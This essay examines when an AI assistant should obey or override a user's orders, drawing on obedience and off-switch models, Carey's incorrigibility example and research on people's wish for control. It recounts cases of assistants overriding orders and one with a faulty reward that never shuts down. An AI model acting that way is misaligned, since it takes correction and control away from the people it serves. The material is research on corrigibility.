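# Inferring how much each person wants to stay in control

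## Why assistants were meant to obey, and what the wish for control adds

An AI assistant acts for a person, for example by booking her travel, driving her car or editing her files. When she gives it an order, it can obey, or it can override her and do what it estimates she would prefer. AI safety researchers have mostly judged that choice by which policy gets the person more of what she values. But people also differ in how much they want to decide things themselves, and the same person may want to keep control of one decision and gladly hand over another. An assistant might estimate this wish as well, and defer more to people who hold it strongly. The difficulty is that researchers originally recommended obedience because such estimates can be wrong.

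Suppose a woman has booked nine flights through her assistant, all with late departures, and today she orders the 6:10. The assistant estimates from those bookings that she would much prefer the 11:00, so the order looks like a mistake. It may be one, or she may have a reason the assistant has no record of, such as a funeral at noon. Or the 11:00 might suit her better, and she would still be annoyed to be booked on it because she asked for the 6:10.

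### Orders as evidence

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled this choice in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017). Their example is a self-driving car. It should give way when its owner takes over because the car is going too fast in the snow, but it should not let a child switch on manual driving by accident. Disobedience here means disobeying the user. Whether a system obeys its developer is a separate matter, and *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) makes the same distinction.

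In the model a person and an assistant meet repeatedly. At each step she orders an action, the assistant observes the order, and then it takes an action of its own choosing, which may or may not be the one she ordered. Both share one measure of success. The reward from action a in situation s is a weighted sum of the action's features:

R(s, a) = θ · φ(s, a)

For flights, the features φ might be price, departure hour and number of changes, and the weights θ express how much she cares about each. She knows θ, but the assistant can learn it only from her orders. Estimating what a person values from her orders, choices or reactions is called preference inference.

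Her orders are informative but fallible. Milli and colleagues assume that she is noisily rational, which means that she chooses better options more often than worse ones, but not always. The probability that she orders a is proportional to exp(R(s, a)/β). With β near zero she always orders the best action, and as β grows her orders approach random picks. (In the general version today's action can change tomorrow's situation; the researchers set that aside for most of their analysis, and each step stands alone.)

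Obedience is the probability that the assistant does what the person ordered. The autonomy advantage, Δ, is the reward she can expect from the assistant's action minus the reward she could expect from her order.

Suppose one of the two flights is worth one unit more to her than the other, the assistant starts with even odds on which one, and β is 1. She then orders the better flight about 73 per cent of the time, and each order multiplies the assistant's odds in favour of the flight she ordered by about 2.7. Today's order counts as much as each of the nine before it, so nine orders for the late flight and today's for the early one leave a net eight in favour of late, which makes the odds roughly 3,000 to 1.

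The main theorem is that, when the model is right, inference does at least as well as blind obedience, and does better if the person sometimes errs. The best assistant averages the possible weights in proportion to their probability given all the person's orders so far (the posterior mean), and takes the action that scores highest under that average. It can always obey, so it does something else only when the alternative has a higher expected reward given everything it has observed, including today's order. Δ therefore cannot fall below zero. The best assistant always obeys only if the person never errs. The guarantee is an average over the people and orders that the model describes, so inference can still do worse than obedience in a single case, such as that of the woman who ordered the 6:10.

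An assistant that always follows her orders can do no better than those orders, so it must sometimes disobey to gain any advantage. Milli and colleagues worked out that if the assistant's estimate converges on her true weights, it ends up obeying only when her order is already the best available, so its obedience drops to the share of orders for which this is true. In their simulation, with ten possible actions, ten features and β set to 2, obedience did fall as the assistant learned. People who err more gain more in the end, but they may gain less at first because the assistant learns more slowly from their noisier orders.

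The model above is an idealisation. Developers have mostly built assistants by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a system on people's judgements of its output. *AssistanceZero* (2025) describes this as the dominant technique and presents work on scaling up a possible alternative, assistance games, which are closely related to the model. The model is still useful because it shows clearly what an assistant would need to get right before anyone let it override orders.

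### The errors that spoke for obedience

Milli and colleagues thought that an assistant's model of human preferences would almost certainly be wrong somewhere, because those preferences are so complex. So they introduced several kinds of error into their own assistant's model to see what happened.

The most damaging fault was a missing feature, which makes the model misspecified, meaning that no setting of its weights can represent the truth. Suppose the assistant tracks only price and departure hour, and the woman picks the middle one of three flights that are evenly spaced in both, with later flights costing more. Whatever the weights, the value of the middle flight is exactly the average of the other two, so it can never be higher than both. Milli and colleagues call such an order dominated, and an assistant that acts on its estimate will not follow it, however often she repeats it. She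 might have picked that flight because her brother finishes work at the right time to meet her at the airport. The model has no feature for this, so the assistant can only treat the order as a mistake.

In the simulations, an assistant with missing features obeyed less than it should have. It could also leave the person worse off than an assistant that simply did what she told it.

Superfluous features had the opposite effect. An assistant that also tracked something irrelevant, such as the colour of the aircraft, obeyed more than one with exactly the right features. It still did better than blind obedience, and its advantage still converged on the maximum, since with enough orders it can learn that colour has a weight of zero. It obeyed more because a model with more features can explain more orders. With price as the only feature, only the cheapest and most expensive of ten flights can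 ever be best, so an order for any of the other eight looks like an error. With nine or more independent features, each of the ten flights is best under some set of weights. Extra features also let the assistant reconcile more of her orders with one another before it has to treat one as noise. Milli and colleagues concluded that designers should err towards the more complex model.

They also turned this into a test for missing features. The test relies on maximum likelihood, which estimates the weights by choosing those that make her orders most probable. After a single order, an assistant using this estimate obeys whenever any weights would justify the order, provided the designer caps the size of the weights (without a cap, the estimate does not exist). No other assistant that acts on an estimate of the weights is more obedient to a first order. An assistant with the right features should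 therefore agree with nearly every order when it considers each one alone.

The test begins with an opening period in which the assistant obeys regardless of its estimate. For each order, it fits the weights to that order alone and checks whether those weights would have led it to the same action. If the share of matches falls noticeably below one, some feature is probably missing, and the assistant goes on obeying indefinitely. Otherwise it begins to act on its estimate. Milli and colleagues used the first ten orders as the opening period. Their assistant did better than one that skipped the test when its model lacked features, and just as well when no features were missing.

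The test detects large gaps more easily than small ones. In a setting like the simulations, an assistant that lacks one of ten relevant features would pass every time, because nine independent features are enough to justify any single choice among ten options. Requiring the assistant to fit several orders at once would be stricter, but then the person's ordinary mistakes would also make it fail.

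*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes another case that the test misses. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind these models, in which a person and a machine both pursue the person's goals, which only she knows.) Suppose she always orders the better of two actions, but the assistant's model cannot tell them apart and the assistant always performs the worse one. It predicts her orders perfectly, so it passes the test. It then does the wrong thing for as long as it runs, and if the better action is shutting down, it never shuts down.

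A wrong model of the person's noise matters less, at least for the maximum likelihood method. Her orders depend on the weights only through the ratio θ/β, so an assistant that assumes twice the true noise infers weights twice as large, in the same proportions, and books the same flight. The posterior mean lacks this protection because the assumed noise determines how much her orders count relative to the assistant's prior beliefs. An assistant that assumes too little noise mistakes her slips for preferences, and one that assumes too much mostly ignores her orders. Milli and colleagues took this as a reason to prefer maximum likelihood, the cruder method, over the posterior mean, which is optimal in theory. However, maximum likelihood is protected only against errors in the amount of noise. They concede that people are not truly noisily rational, and no value of β fits someone whose mistakes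 all lean one way, such as a traveller who always forgets how tired she will be.

The remaining issue is the prior, the probabilities that the assistant gives to the possible weights before it has seen any orders. The theorem in favour of inference assumes that the prior is correct. With some priors, an assistant that uses the posterior mean may refuse even a first order that some weights would justify. Enough evidence will usually correct a prior that leans the wrong way, but no amount can correct one that gives the true weights zero probability.

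Carey's paper shows how much harm a fault of this sort can do. In his game, a risky action is worth either 2 or −50 to the person, with equal chances, and a safe one is worth 1. Nine assistants in ten have the right reward function. The tenth has a sign error that makes the risky action look good in both cases, so it takes that action even if she orders it not to. One time in twenty, then, she loses 50. That alone lowers her average reward by 2.5, and she can never gain more than 2, so the game isn't worth playing, whatever orders she gives. Carey adds that a faulty prior causes the same problem with only trivial changes to the example.

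*The Specification Trap* (2025) questions a more basic assumption of these models, which is that some utility function describes the person. The models only let the assistant be unsure which one. If some of her values can't be measured on a common scale, there may be no true weights to find, and adding features will not help.

Milli and colleagues advised designers to aim, in the long run, for assistants that judge for themselves when to follow an order, because the person benefits if the assistant has a good model. In the meantime, they said, assistants should err on the side of obedience.

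### Letting the person decide

An assistant can also let the person decide whether its plan goes ahead, and Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked when it has reason to. Their assistant can act on its plan at once, switch itself off, or announce the plan and wait while the person decides whether to switch it off. Suppose the plan is equally likely to be worth 4 or −6 to her, and she knows which. Acting at once is then worth −1 on average, switching off is worth 0, and waiting is worth 2, because she allows the good plan and stops the bad one. If she never errs, waiting is always at least as good as the other options, and it is strictly better whenever the assistant thinks the plan could turn out either way. Her mistakes reduce the value of waiting. In this example, waiting is no better than switching off once she decides wrongly four times in ten. For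 the same reason, a car that takes a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, extended the result to any belief and any pattern of human error. They showed that whether to defer depends on how confident the assistant is in its own decision and in hers. An assistant that is certain of its estimate has no reason to wait for someone it considers fallible, so a missing feature that makes it overconfident also removes its reason to defer.

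### What deciding is worth apart from the outcome

In both models, the person cares only about the flight. The reward R(s, a) depends on the situation and the action, and has no term for who chose the action. The off-switch game likewise gives her the same reward whether the assistant acts alone or after she approves. If the assistant books her on the 11:00 flight against her order, she is as well off in these models as if she had ordered it.

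Real people often do mind. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites research in which restricting people's choices made a task feel less autonomous and less meaningful, even where their performance improved. Economists have tried to put a price on the difference. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2013), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, divided the value of holding a decision into an instrumental part, which comes from getting a better outcome, and an intrinsic part, which remains when the outcome is set aside. In their experiments a participant could keep a decision or delegate it, that is, hand it to someone else before anyone had made it. At the point where she does not mind either way, the following holds:

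value of the outcome if she decides + intrinsic value of deciding = value of the outcome if the other person decides

Each outcome here is a lottery, and its value is the sure sum that she would accept in its place.

The same division works for a person and her assistant. The instrumental benefit of choosing, B, is how much better she expects the outcome to be if she decides herself. Her control value, K, is what deciding herself is worth to her apart from the outcome. She prefers to decide when B + K is greater than zero, and the equation above marks the point where the two cancel. B is negative when she expects someone else to do better, such as someone who knows the tax rules preparing her return. K can also be negative. Freundt, Herz and Kopp found in *Choosing (not) to choose* that a majority valued choosing for themselves and a substantial minority were averse to it. In *A Cross-Country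 Study of Preferences for Choice Autonomy*, Freundt and Herz define the preference for choice autonomy as preferring to make one's own choice even where choosing has no instrumental value (B = 0), which fits K closely.

K is specific to a particular decision, while desire for control, which psychologists measure with questionnaires, is a person's general wish to control the events of her life. Someone with a strong desire for control may still put a low K on the choice of printer paper.

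An assistant that already has an order also needs to consider the gain from overriding, G, which is how much better the outcome would be if it overrode the order, leaving control value aside. B is her own expectation about a decision that nobody has made yet, while G depends on how things would actually turn out if the assistant overrode an order she has already given. Both can be positive. For example, she may be confident that she picks flights better than any software, and be wrong about the 6:10. The autonomy advantage of Milli and colleagues is the average of G over all occasions, counting zero whenever the assistant obeys.

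The assistant estimates G but never observes it. A missing feature, a wrong noise model or a wrong prior can each distort the estimate. If its model leaves out the funeral, for example, the assistant may estimate G for the 11:00 at +1 when the true value is −50.

The gain can also be positive when she makes no mistakes, because private knowledge can give the assistant a good reason to act without her. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the person is perfectly rational and the assistant still does better by not always waiting for her. She wants to delete some files. Only she knows which of two operating systems she runs, and only the assistant knows which of them the deletion code fits. Code for the old system fails harmlessly on the new one, for a payoff of −1. Code for the new system crashes the old one, for a payoff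 of −5. If the assistant always asks, the average payoff is 1. If it runs the old code straight away and asks only about the new code, the average rises to 1.75.

K changes what such gains are worth to her. If an override improves the outcome by one unit but takes away a say she values at two, she gets a better flight but is worse off overall. In Milli and colleagues' terms, K is a missing feature, because it concerns who made the decision and no description of the flights includes that. A designer could add a feature that equals one when the assistant's action matches the order and zero otherwise, but learning its weight from the same fallible orders may bring back the old errors.

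### Choosing, ordering and stopping

A person who wants to stay in control may want one or more of three things: to make a choice herself, to have the assistant carry out an order once she has given it, or to be able to stop the assistant, whatever it is doing and whoever decided on it. The traveller could say "book me something" one week and never look at the list, then name the 6:10 the next week and resent getting anything else. In both weeks she would expect the cancel button to work. In the survey in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), participants were often willing to let AI do substantial parts of a task while they stayed involved, kept oversight or had the final decision.

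K measures the wish to choose, but researchers disagree about what that wish consists of. In *Decision Rights*, Neri and Rommeswinkel (2018) distinguished freedom, where my preferences determine my outcome, from power, where my preferences determine your outcome, and interference, where your preferences determine my outcome. Participants in their experiment bid for the right to decide, and dislike of interference best explained how most of them behaved. *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights* (2020) reported experiments in France and Japan that pointed to self-reliance as the only significant motive. In *The Role of Non-Interference in Preferences for Autonomy in Pay*, Pikulina and Tergiman (2020) found that most subjects would not pay to reduce interference when they gained nothing else by doing so.

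The disagreement matters when an assistant overrides the woman. On Neri and Rommeswinkel's definition, interference requires someone else whose preferences shape the result, so an assistant that acts purely on its estimate of her own preferences might not interfere with her. But if she values self-reliance, she loses something when the assistant overrides her, however accurate its estimate.

Once a person has made a choice, she may also want her order carried out. Bartling and his co-authors quote a description of this wish from Adam Smith's lectures of 1762–63. Smith thought that a democracy of slave holders would never abolish slavery, partly because of the pleasure men take in having things done "by their express orders". Someone who sends back a dish she did not order may feel a milder form of the same wish. Obedience, as Milli and colleagues use the term, serves this wish directly. The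 delegation experiment gives little evidence of how strong the wish is, however, because participants either keep the decision or give it away, and nobody ignores an order they have already given. Being overruled after giving an order may well be worse for a person than not being asked, so a value of K from such an experiment could understate how much she loses when she is overridden.

In the off-switch game, the assistant lets the person shut it down because it is uncertain about her preferences. *Human Control* (2023) gives demanding conditions under which such an assistant can be relied on to shut down when it should, including that she never asks for an unnecessary shutdown and that the assistant knows everything she has observed. Carey objected that a stop button is needed when the rest of the system has failed, so it should not depend on a correct prior or reward function. He wanted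 a small module, simple enough for engineers to verify, that shuts the system down on command. When he hard-coded obedience to the shutdown order in the game where the person had expected to lose, she could again expect to come out ahead, by 0.9 on average. This worked only as long as the assistant could not bypass the point at which she could give the order.

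## Asking people with a questionnaire

Since 1979, psychologists have measured people's desire for control with a questionnaire, Burger and Cooper's Desirability of Control Scale. A designer may find it attractive because a new user can fill it in before giving any orders, but it does not measure K for a particular decision.

### The twenty statements

The respondent rates each of the scale's 20 statements from 1 (does not apply to me at all) to 7 (always applies to me). McCutcheon (2000), in *The Desirability of Control Scale*, quotes two of them: "I enjoy making my own decisions" and "I would prefer to be a leader than a follower". Five of the 20 express a weaker desire for control, such as "Others usually know what is best for me". The scorer subtracts the answers to these five from 8, so a 7 counts as 1. The total ranges from 20 to 140, and a higher total means a stronger desire for control.

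Most people report wanting a good deal of control. Burger and Cooper's 453 students averaged 100.5, or about 5 per statement, with a standard deviation of 11.8. Someone who answers 4 to every statement scores 80, which looks neutral but would put her at about the 4th percentile of those students.

The total score combines several different wishes. The Academic College of Tel Aviv-Yaffo's *The Desirability of Control Scale (DC)* (2024) lists all 20 statements in Hebrew. Some are about making one's own choices, others about avoiding being told what to do, and others about influencing people or giving orders rather than taking them. These resemble the freedom, interference and power that Neri and Rommeswinkel separated in their experiment. Two people might both score 100, one because she likes directing others, though she doesn't care who picks her flights, and the other because she hates having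 her own choices overruled, though she doesn't want to lead anybody. An assistant would need to treat them differently.

One statement, about usually handling situations better than others, is closer to B, the better outcome a person expects from deciding herself, than to K. Another is about wanting to know a lot about a task before starting it, which an assistant could satisfy by explaining its plans without handing over any decisions. Ramakers, Fonteyne and colleagues, in *The Need for Controllability and Predictability questionnaire (NCP-q)*, name both needs, controllability and predictability, in a questionnaire for patients with physical symptoms.

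Scoring each wish separately would help, but researchers disagree on how to group the statements. In *To Accept One's Fate or Be Its Master*, Eisen, Ishii and colleagues (2016) gave the scale to students in the United States, Germany and Japan. They tested the original grouping into five factors, which are sets of statements that people tend to answer alike. They called the fit moderately good, but it scored only 0.75 on the comparative fit index, where 1 is perfect and researchers usually want at least 0.90. In *Measuring the Desire for Control*, De Miguel Calvo, Martín Sanz and colleagues (2013) studied 1,999 people in Spain and found four groups instead: forecast, autonomy, power and influence, and reactance (resistance to pressure from others). Their model fitted much better, at 0.93.

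### How precise a score is

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people rather than noise, such as a misread statement. One estimate, internal consistency, depends on how well the 20 answers agree with one another at a single sitting. Burger and Cooper obtained 0.80 and 0.81 in their two samples. Later figures are similar, including those in *Dimensions of control and their relation to disordered eating behaviours* (Froreich, Vartanian and colleagues, 2016) and *Antecedents of the Attitudes Toward Singlehood Among Young Adults* (Tan, Cheng and colleagues, 2021).

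| Sample | People | Internal consistency | Average total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida adults, first study (McCutcheon) | 94 | 0.78 | 102.0 |
| Florida adults, second study (McCutcheon) | 109 | 0.76 | 101.1 |
| US women aged 19 to 40 (Froreich and colleagues) | 175 | 0.83 | 98.3 |
| US students (Eisen and colleagues) | 131 | 0.81 | 99.0 |
| German students (Eisen and colleagues) | 86 | 0.73 | 99.4 |
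| Japanese students (Eisen and colleagues) | 81 | 0.80 | 87.8 |
| Students in Malaysia, Japan and India (Tan and colleagues) | 1,108 | 0.80 | 90.1 |

(Eisen and colleagues reported averages per statement, which the table multiplies by 20.)

The other common estimate comes from giving the same people the scale twice. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.75 in the original work and at 0.71 among 111 people in the Spanish study.

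These figures are respectable for a personality questionnaire, but they leave a lot of uncertainty about any one person. The usual formula for the error in a single score is:

standard error = standard deviation × √(1 − reliability)

With a reliability of 0.80, the standard error is about 0.45 standard deviations, or 5.3 points if the standard deviation is 11.8. Suppose a woman scores 100.5, the average. A 95 per cent range extends about two standard errors either way, so her true level could be anywhere from 90 to 111, or from about the 19th percentile to the 81st. With the retest figure of 0.75, which also counts changes between the two occasions as error, the range widens to between the 16th and 84th percentiles.

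Now suppose she scores 112, one standard deviation above average. Part of a high score is usually luck, so the best estimate of her true level is about 110, a fifth of the way back towards the average. The 95 per cent range for her true level runs from just above the middle of the population to about the 96th percentile. Two users' scores would have to differ by about 15 points for a designer to be similarly confident that their true levels differ.

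Sorting users into two types makes matters worse. If a designer splits them at the average score into those who like control and those who are happy to delegate, about 15 per cent will be put in the wrong group, assuming normally distributed scores and a reliability of 0.80. Most of these people are near the average, where an assistant has the least reason to treat users on either side of the split very differently.

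### Wanting control and believing one has it

Desire for control is easy to confuse with several beliefs. Locus of control is a person's belief about what causes the events in her life, which may be her own actions, powerful people or chance. Self-efficacy is her belief that she can do what a situation requires. Trust here is her belief that the assistant will act competently and in her interest.

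A traveller may think the weather causes delays and still insist on choosing her flight. She may be good at finding flights but hate doing it. She may trust her assistant completely and still want to choose. In the terms used earlier, self-efficacy tends to raise B and trust tends to lower it, but neither belief determines K.

The measures overlap in practice. The Academic College of Tel Aviv-Yaffo reports that in the original research, desire for control scores correlated at only −0.19 with Rotter's locus of control scale; people who attributed events to their own actions tended to want slightly more control. Froreich and colleagues found stronger correlations among 175 women who completed six measures of control. Desire for control correlated at 0.37 with believing that outcomes depend on one's own actions, at 0.51 with a sense of mastery, and at 0.53 with a positive sense of control, a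 scale that includes self-efficacy.

A correlation of 0.53 means that the two scores share a little over a quarter of their variation, so they are related but far from interchangeable. In that sample, women with a weaker sense of control tended to report more symptoms of disordered eating, while desire for control had almost no relation to the symptoms.

The overlap is a problem for an assistant because a high score may come partly from confidence, which may be misplaced. Burger and Cooper found that only people with a high desire for control believed they could influence chance outcomes. If such a person orders the 6:10, she may expect too much from her own choice, so her B would be high even when G, the true gain from overriding her, is positive. The assistant can't tell from her score how much she would still want to decide if she learned that it chose better.

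### What high and low scorers do differently

Burger's own experiments are among the clearest evidence that the scale predicts behaviour. In *Desire for Control and Conformity to a Perceived Norm*, Burger (1987) expected people with a high desire for control to resist majority opinion, because agreeing would make them feel less independent. In each of three experiments, he split students at the middle score into a high and a low half.

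First, 71 students read an editorial, supposedly by a college sports official, that proposed freeing athletes from the university's academic requirements. Half of them also read invented survey results in which most students supported the plan. Low scorers agreed with the editorial more when it included the survey (23.7 against 18.5 on the agreement measure), while high scorers agreed less (16.4 against 20.8). Burger interpreted the drop as reactance. However, his follow-up test found a reliable difference only between the high and low scorers who had both seen the survey, so the drop among high scorers could have been chance.

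Next he asked 40 students to rate how funny ten dull newspaper cartoons were, on a scale from 1 to 100. Some rated them without other participants present. Others went last, after three accomplices posing as students had given ratings that averaged about 70. Students who heard the accomplices gave higher ratings than those who did not, by about 30 points among low scorers and about 13 points among high scorers.

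The mere presence of other people might have made the cartoons seem funnier, so Burger repeated the experiment with 55 students and added accomplices who gave low ratings, averaging about 19. Low scorers' ratings averaged 71 after accomplices rated the cartoons highly, 46 without accomplices, and 21 after accomplices gave low ratings. High scorers' ratings averaged 65, 49 and 28, so they also followed the accomplices, but less closely. Burger conceded that some students may have changed how they used the 100-point scale rather than how funny they found the cartoons.

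These results suggest that an assistant arguing for the 11:00 flight may not persuade a high scorer by telling her what most travellers choose, and might even put her off. Burger suggested that a persuasive message could include such information while stressing that the audience is free to choose. But nobody in his experiments had to choose between keeping a decision and handing it over, so the results are only indirect evidence about delegation.

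McCutcheon checked the scale against the judgement of people who knew the respondents. He read graduate students a description of people with high and low desire for control. The students then recruited 94 adults and, before the adults filled in the scale, named any they felt certain fitted either description. The 30 people named as high averaged 109.5 on the scale, and the 15 named as low averaged 90.5.

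That is a large difference, and it is reassuring that acquaintances can see what the scale measures. But the difference is almost the same size as the range of uncertainty around a single average score, which runs from 90 to 111. The groups also overlapped. If scores in both were normally distributed, a random person from the low group would outscore a random person from the high group about one time in seven. The recruiters also named only the clear cases, leaving out more than half of the participants.

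A second check was less successful. Other recruiters named people as likely or unlikely to seek leadership in a group. Those named as likely averaged 104.3 and those named as unlikely averaged 98.7, a difference that chance could explain. This may be because people can want control over their own lives without wanting to lead others.

The workplace study by Eisen and colleagues comes closer to the decisions that people might share with someone else. Participants read about two choices between jobs. The first was between pay based on performance and pay based on years of service, and the second was between a job that suited their own ambitions and one their parents preferred. After each, participants rated their preference and several reasons for it on nine-point scales, and the researchers averaged the ratings. A higher average meant a preference for individual reward or for following one's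 own ambitions.

Among the students, Germans and Americans scored higher than Japanese on desire for control and leaned further towards performance pay. The gap in average pay preference between Japanese and Germans was 0.74 points, but only 0.04 once the researchers took desire for control into account. The gap between Japanese and Americans shrank from 1.39 to 0.98. In the choice involving parents, desire for control accounted for part of the difference between Japanese and Germans, but the evidence was too weak to show the same for Japanese and Americans.

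The researchers then repeated the study with 343 working adults. Desire for control again accounted for part of the difference between Japanese and Americans over pay, and for part of both differences over family opinion. But German and Japanese adults did not differ reliably over pay, even though they differed more in desire for control than the students had. Germans and Americans had nearly identical average scores on the scale in both studies, yet Americans preferred performance pay more strongly, so other things clearly affect that choice too. The choices were also hypothetical, and participants answered everything in one sitting, which can make their answers more consistent with each other than their behaviour would be.

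### Flattering answers and different languages

People may answer in the way that makes them look good. For example, one of the reversed statements describes waiting for someone else to solve one's problems, which is generally less admirable than being decisive. This bias seems to have been small in the original research, where scores correlated at only 0.11 with a standard measure of the tendency to give socially approved answers.

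But those respondents had little to gain from a particular score. An employee whose manager will see her answers has a reason to appear independent, or perhaps cooperative. A user who knows that a high score makes the assistant more obedient may exaggerate how much she wants control. The designer would then have a poor measure of her personality but a fairly good indication of how she wants the assistant to behave.

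A habit of agreeing with statements also raises the total. Agreement adds to the score on 15 statements and subtracts from it on only the five reversed ones, so someone who marks every answer one point higher gains ten points overall, which is most of a standard deviation. With ten statements in each direction, the effect would cancel out.

Scores are also hard to compare between languages. Eisen and colleagues had independent translators turn the German and Japanese versions back into English, then checked the results against the original. This catches mistakes in wording, but it can't establish that people with equally strong wishes choose the same number. If respondents in one country tend to avoid the ends of a scale, their totals move towards 80, and since most people score above 80, their average falls. Japanese adults in the study averaged 83, while the Germans and Americans averaged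 about 99. The Japanese adults may want less control, use the numbers differently, or both. The response labels can also vary. Eisen and colleagues asked how far participants agreed with each statement, whereas Tan and colleagues asked how far it applied to them.

The choice of comparison group can therefore change what an assistant does. The average Japanese adult would be at about the 10th percentile of the German adults, so an assistant using German norms would treat her as someone with little wish to decide, even though she is typical of Japanese adults.

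*Exploring Cultural Differences in the Extent to Which People Perceive and Desire Control*, by Hornsey, Greenaway and colleagues, tested the common claim that people in Western, individualist cultures want more personal control than people in Eastern, collectivist ones. Among 4,726 people in 27 nations, desire for control was lowest in Japan, but the researchers found no other evidence of a general divide. An assistant that generalised from Japan and deferred less to users throughout Asia would be relying on a stereotype.

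### Using a score

A designer can rely on the scale most when she compares groups. Random errors largely cancel in an average, so she could compare 100 high scorers with 100 low scorers to find out whether the high scorers switch off automatic booking more often. She could also use the scale to check that a trial of a new assistant has not recruited only people who like to delegate.

For an individual, a score can at most set a starting point, such as how often the assistant asks before booking anything during the first week. Even that starting point should be modest. If scores correlated at 0.3 with K for choosing flights, knowing a user's score would narrow the designer's uncertainty about her K by less than 5 per cent. The 0.3 is only an illustration, but correlations of about this size are common for the scale. McCutcheon found one of 0.32 with the need to feel unique, and Tan and colleagues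 found one of 0.22 with favourable attitudes to being single. Finding the actual correlation with K would require experiments that compare scores with what people will pay to keep a decision.

The statement in the scale that comes closest to describing the use of an assistant is the reverse-scored one about preferring to leave one's everyday decisions to somebody else. In McCutcheon's second sample, it correlated at only 0.06 with the rest of the scale, the weakest of all 20 statements. It did not stand out as weak in his first sample, so this may be a quirk of the 109 people in the second. If it is not, a person's other 19 answers are a very poor guide to whether she would like to hand over her daily choices.

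A person's score is also the same whether the assistant is booking a flight to a funeral or ordering a box of printer paper. Psychologists have built narrower scales for some settings, and De Miguel Calvo and colleagues cite one for health care and another for examinations. But even these are designed to measure something stable, using statements about what a person usually prefers. Someone who scores 120 may be exhausted on a Friday evening and glad to let the assistant pick any flight that gets her home. To learn that, the assistant would have to ask her about this flight, and each such question takes some of the time and attention she hoped to save by having an assistant.

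## Measuring the wish for control by what people give up for it

Economists measure the wish for control by letting people pay for it, since someone who gives up real money to keep a decision probably gets something in return. But what she gets may simply be a better result. Suppose the traveller's booking site offers her a discount if she lets her assistant pick the flight, and she turns down anything up to £5. The most she will give up in order to decide is

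highest price = B + K

where B is the better outcome she expects from deciding herself and K is her control value. If she expects no improvement, her K is £5. If she thinks her own pick will be worth £8 more to her than the assistant's, her K is −£3, which means she would actually prefer someone else to do the choosing.

The researcher therefore can't infer anything about K from the price without knowing B. The next three experiments differ mainly in how they deal with this problem.

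### Asking people what they expect

Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014), in *The Control Premium*, let people bet on quiz questions. Their 2012 working paper of the same name describes the procedure. Each participant had a partner, and the two were going to take different quizzes of ten logic and reasoning questions. The participant first saw each question from both quizzes for 15 seconds and estimated the chance that the person assigned it would answer correctly. She then made ten choices between a bet that paid $20 if she later answered a particular question correctly and a bet that paid $20 if her partner answered a different one correctly. The screen showed her estimates for the two questions but not the questions themselves.

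Because both bets paid the same prize, her attitude to risk did not matter, and B followed directly from her estimates. If she gave herself a 60 per cent chance of being right and her partner 70 per cent, betting on herself cost her $2 on average by her own estimates. Someone who cared only about money would always bet on the person she thought more likely to be right.

Participants bet on themselves in 64.9 per cent of the decisions. Given their stated beliefs, they would have done so in 56.4 per cent if they had cared only about maximising their expected earnings. Owens and colleagues calculated that the average participant would sacrifice 8 to 15 per cent of her expected earnings from the bets to stay in control. In the working paper, whose percentages differ somewhat from the published ones, this sacrifice is $0.62 to $1.19 per bet, which means the average participant would accept a chance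 of winning about 3 to 6 percentage points lower. But participants varied a lot. The most common premium for control was zero, more than a quarter of participants had a positive one, and some preferred to bet on their partner.

The weak point is the stated beliefs. To reward honest estimates, the researchers compared each one with a random number. If the estimate was higher, the participant got a bet on that question, and if it was lower, she got a lottery with the random number as its chance of winning. Someone who enjoys betting on herself can get that bet more often by overstating her chances, a problem that *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters Controlling for Control* also describes. Overstating makes B look larger and K smaller, so Owens and colleagues think their figure is more likely to be too low than too high.

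They also suspected that participants were reluctant to contradict the numbers on the screen. A further group of 22 people, who saw the actual questions and never gave estimates, bet on themselves more often. This fits the suspicion, but without estimates we can't tell how much of the increase was overconfidence.

Participants may also have avoided betting on a partner because they knew so little about him. To check, Owens and colleagues gave some of them extra information, such as the partner's own estimate, his score on a practice quiz and how many earlier participants had got the question right. They found little evidence that this reduced the premium.

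Every participant took her own quiz, no matter which bets she chose. She paid to have her earnings depend on her own performance, which is closer to self-reliance than to picking one's own flight.

### Fixing the odds

In *The intrinsic value of choice*, Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot (2017) asked fifty people to choose between pairs of coloured shapes and work out what rules, if any, made some shapes better than others. There were no rules, so skill made no difference, and each person was right exactly half the time. After 120 rounds, they saw 120 new pairs and could hand each choice to an algorithm, whose success rate and fee were shown on the screen. In half of these rounds the right shape earned £10, and in the other half the wrong shape cost £10.

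In the rounds with gains, a participant's own choice was worth £5 on average, so she would have earned the most by delegating whenever the algorithm was worth more than £5 after its fee. This was true in half the rounds, but participants delegated in only 29 per cent. The algorithm had to be worth £8.15 before the average participant was as likely to delegate as not, a premium of £3.15 over her own choice. In the rounds with losses, the premium was £4.18.

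Some of this was overconfidence, since participants thought they had picked the right shape 57 per cent of the time. Allowing for each person's estimate of their accuracy reduced the premiums to £2.50 for gains and £3.53 for losses, and the researchers found no reliable difference between the two. Participants also judged quite accurately how well they had delegated. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues inferred that people knowingly gave up money to keep control.

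These are large premiums for a £10 prize, and some of what remains may still be B. The researchers asked each person for one overall estimate of her accuracy, but someone looking for rules may feel sure about some pairs and have no idea about others. If she keeps the pairs she feels sure about, she expects to be right about them more often than her overall estimate implies.

On the other hand, the paper may underestimate how much participants gave up to avoid the algorithms. Participants paid the fee only when the algorithm chose correctly, but the paper's worked example subtracts the whole fee from the algorithm's value. If the analysis did the same, it undervalued the algorithms that participants turned down.

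The participants knew they were delegating to software, so this experiment is the closest of the three to the case of an AI assistant. But the software didn't need to learn their preferences, because everyone wanted the £10. A traveller also worries that her assistant may misunderstand what she likes.

### Making the options equally good

Freundt and colleagues measured K without asking about beliefs. They gave each participant two options that she liked equally. She would get something of the same value to her no matter who chose or how carelessly, so B was zero.

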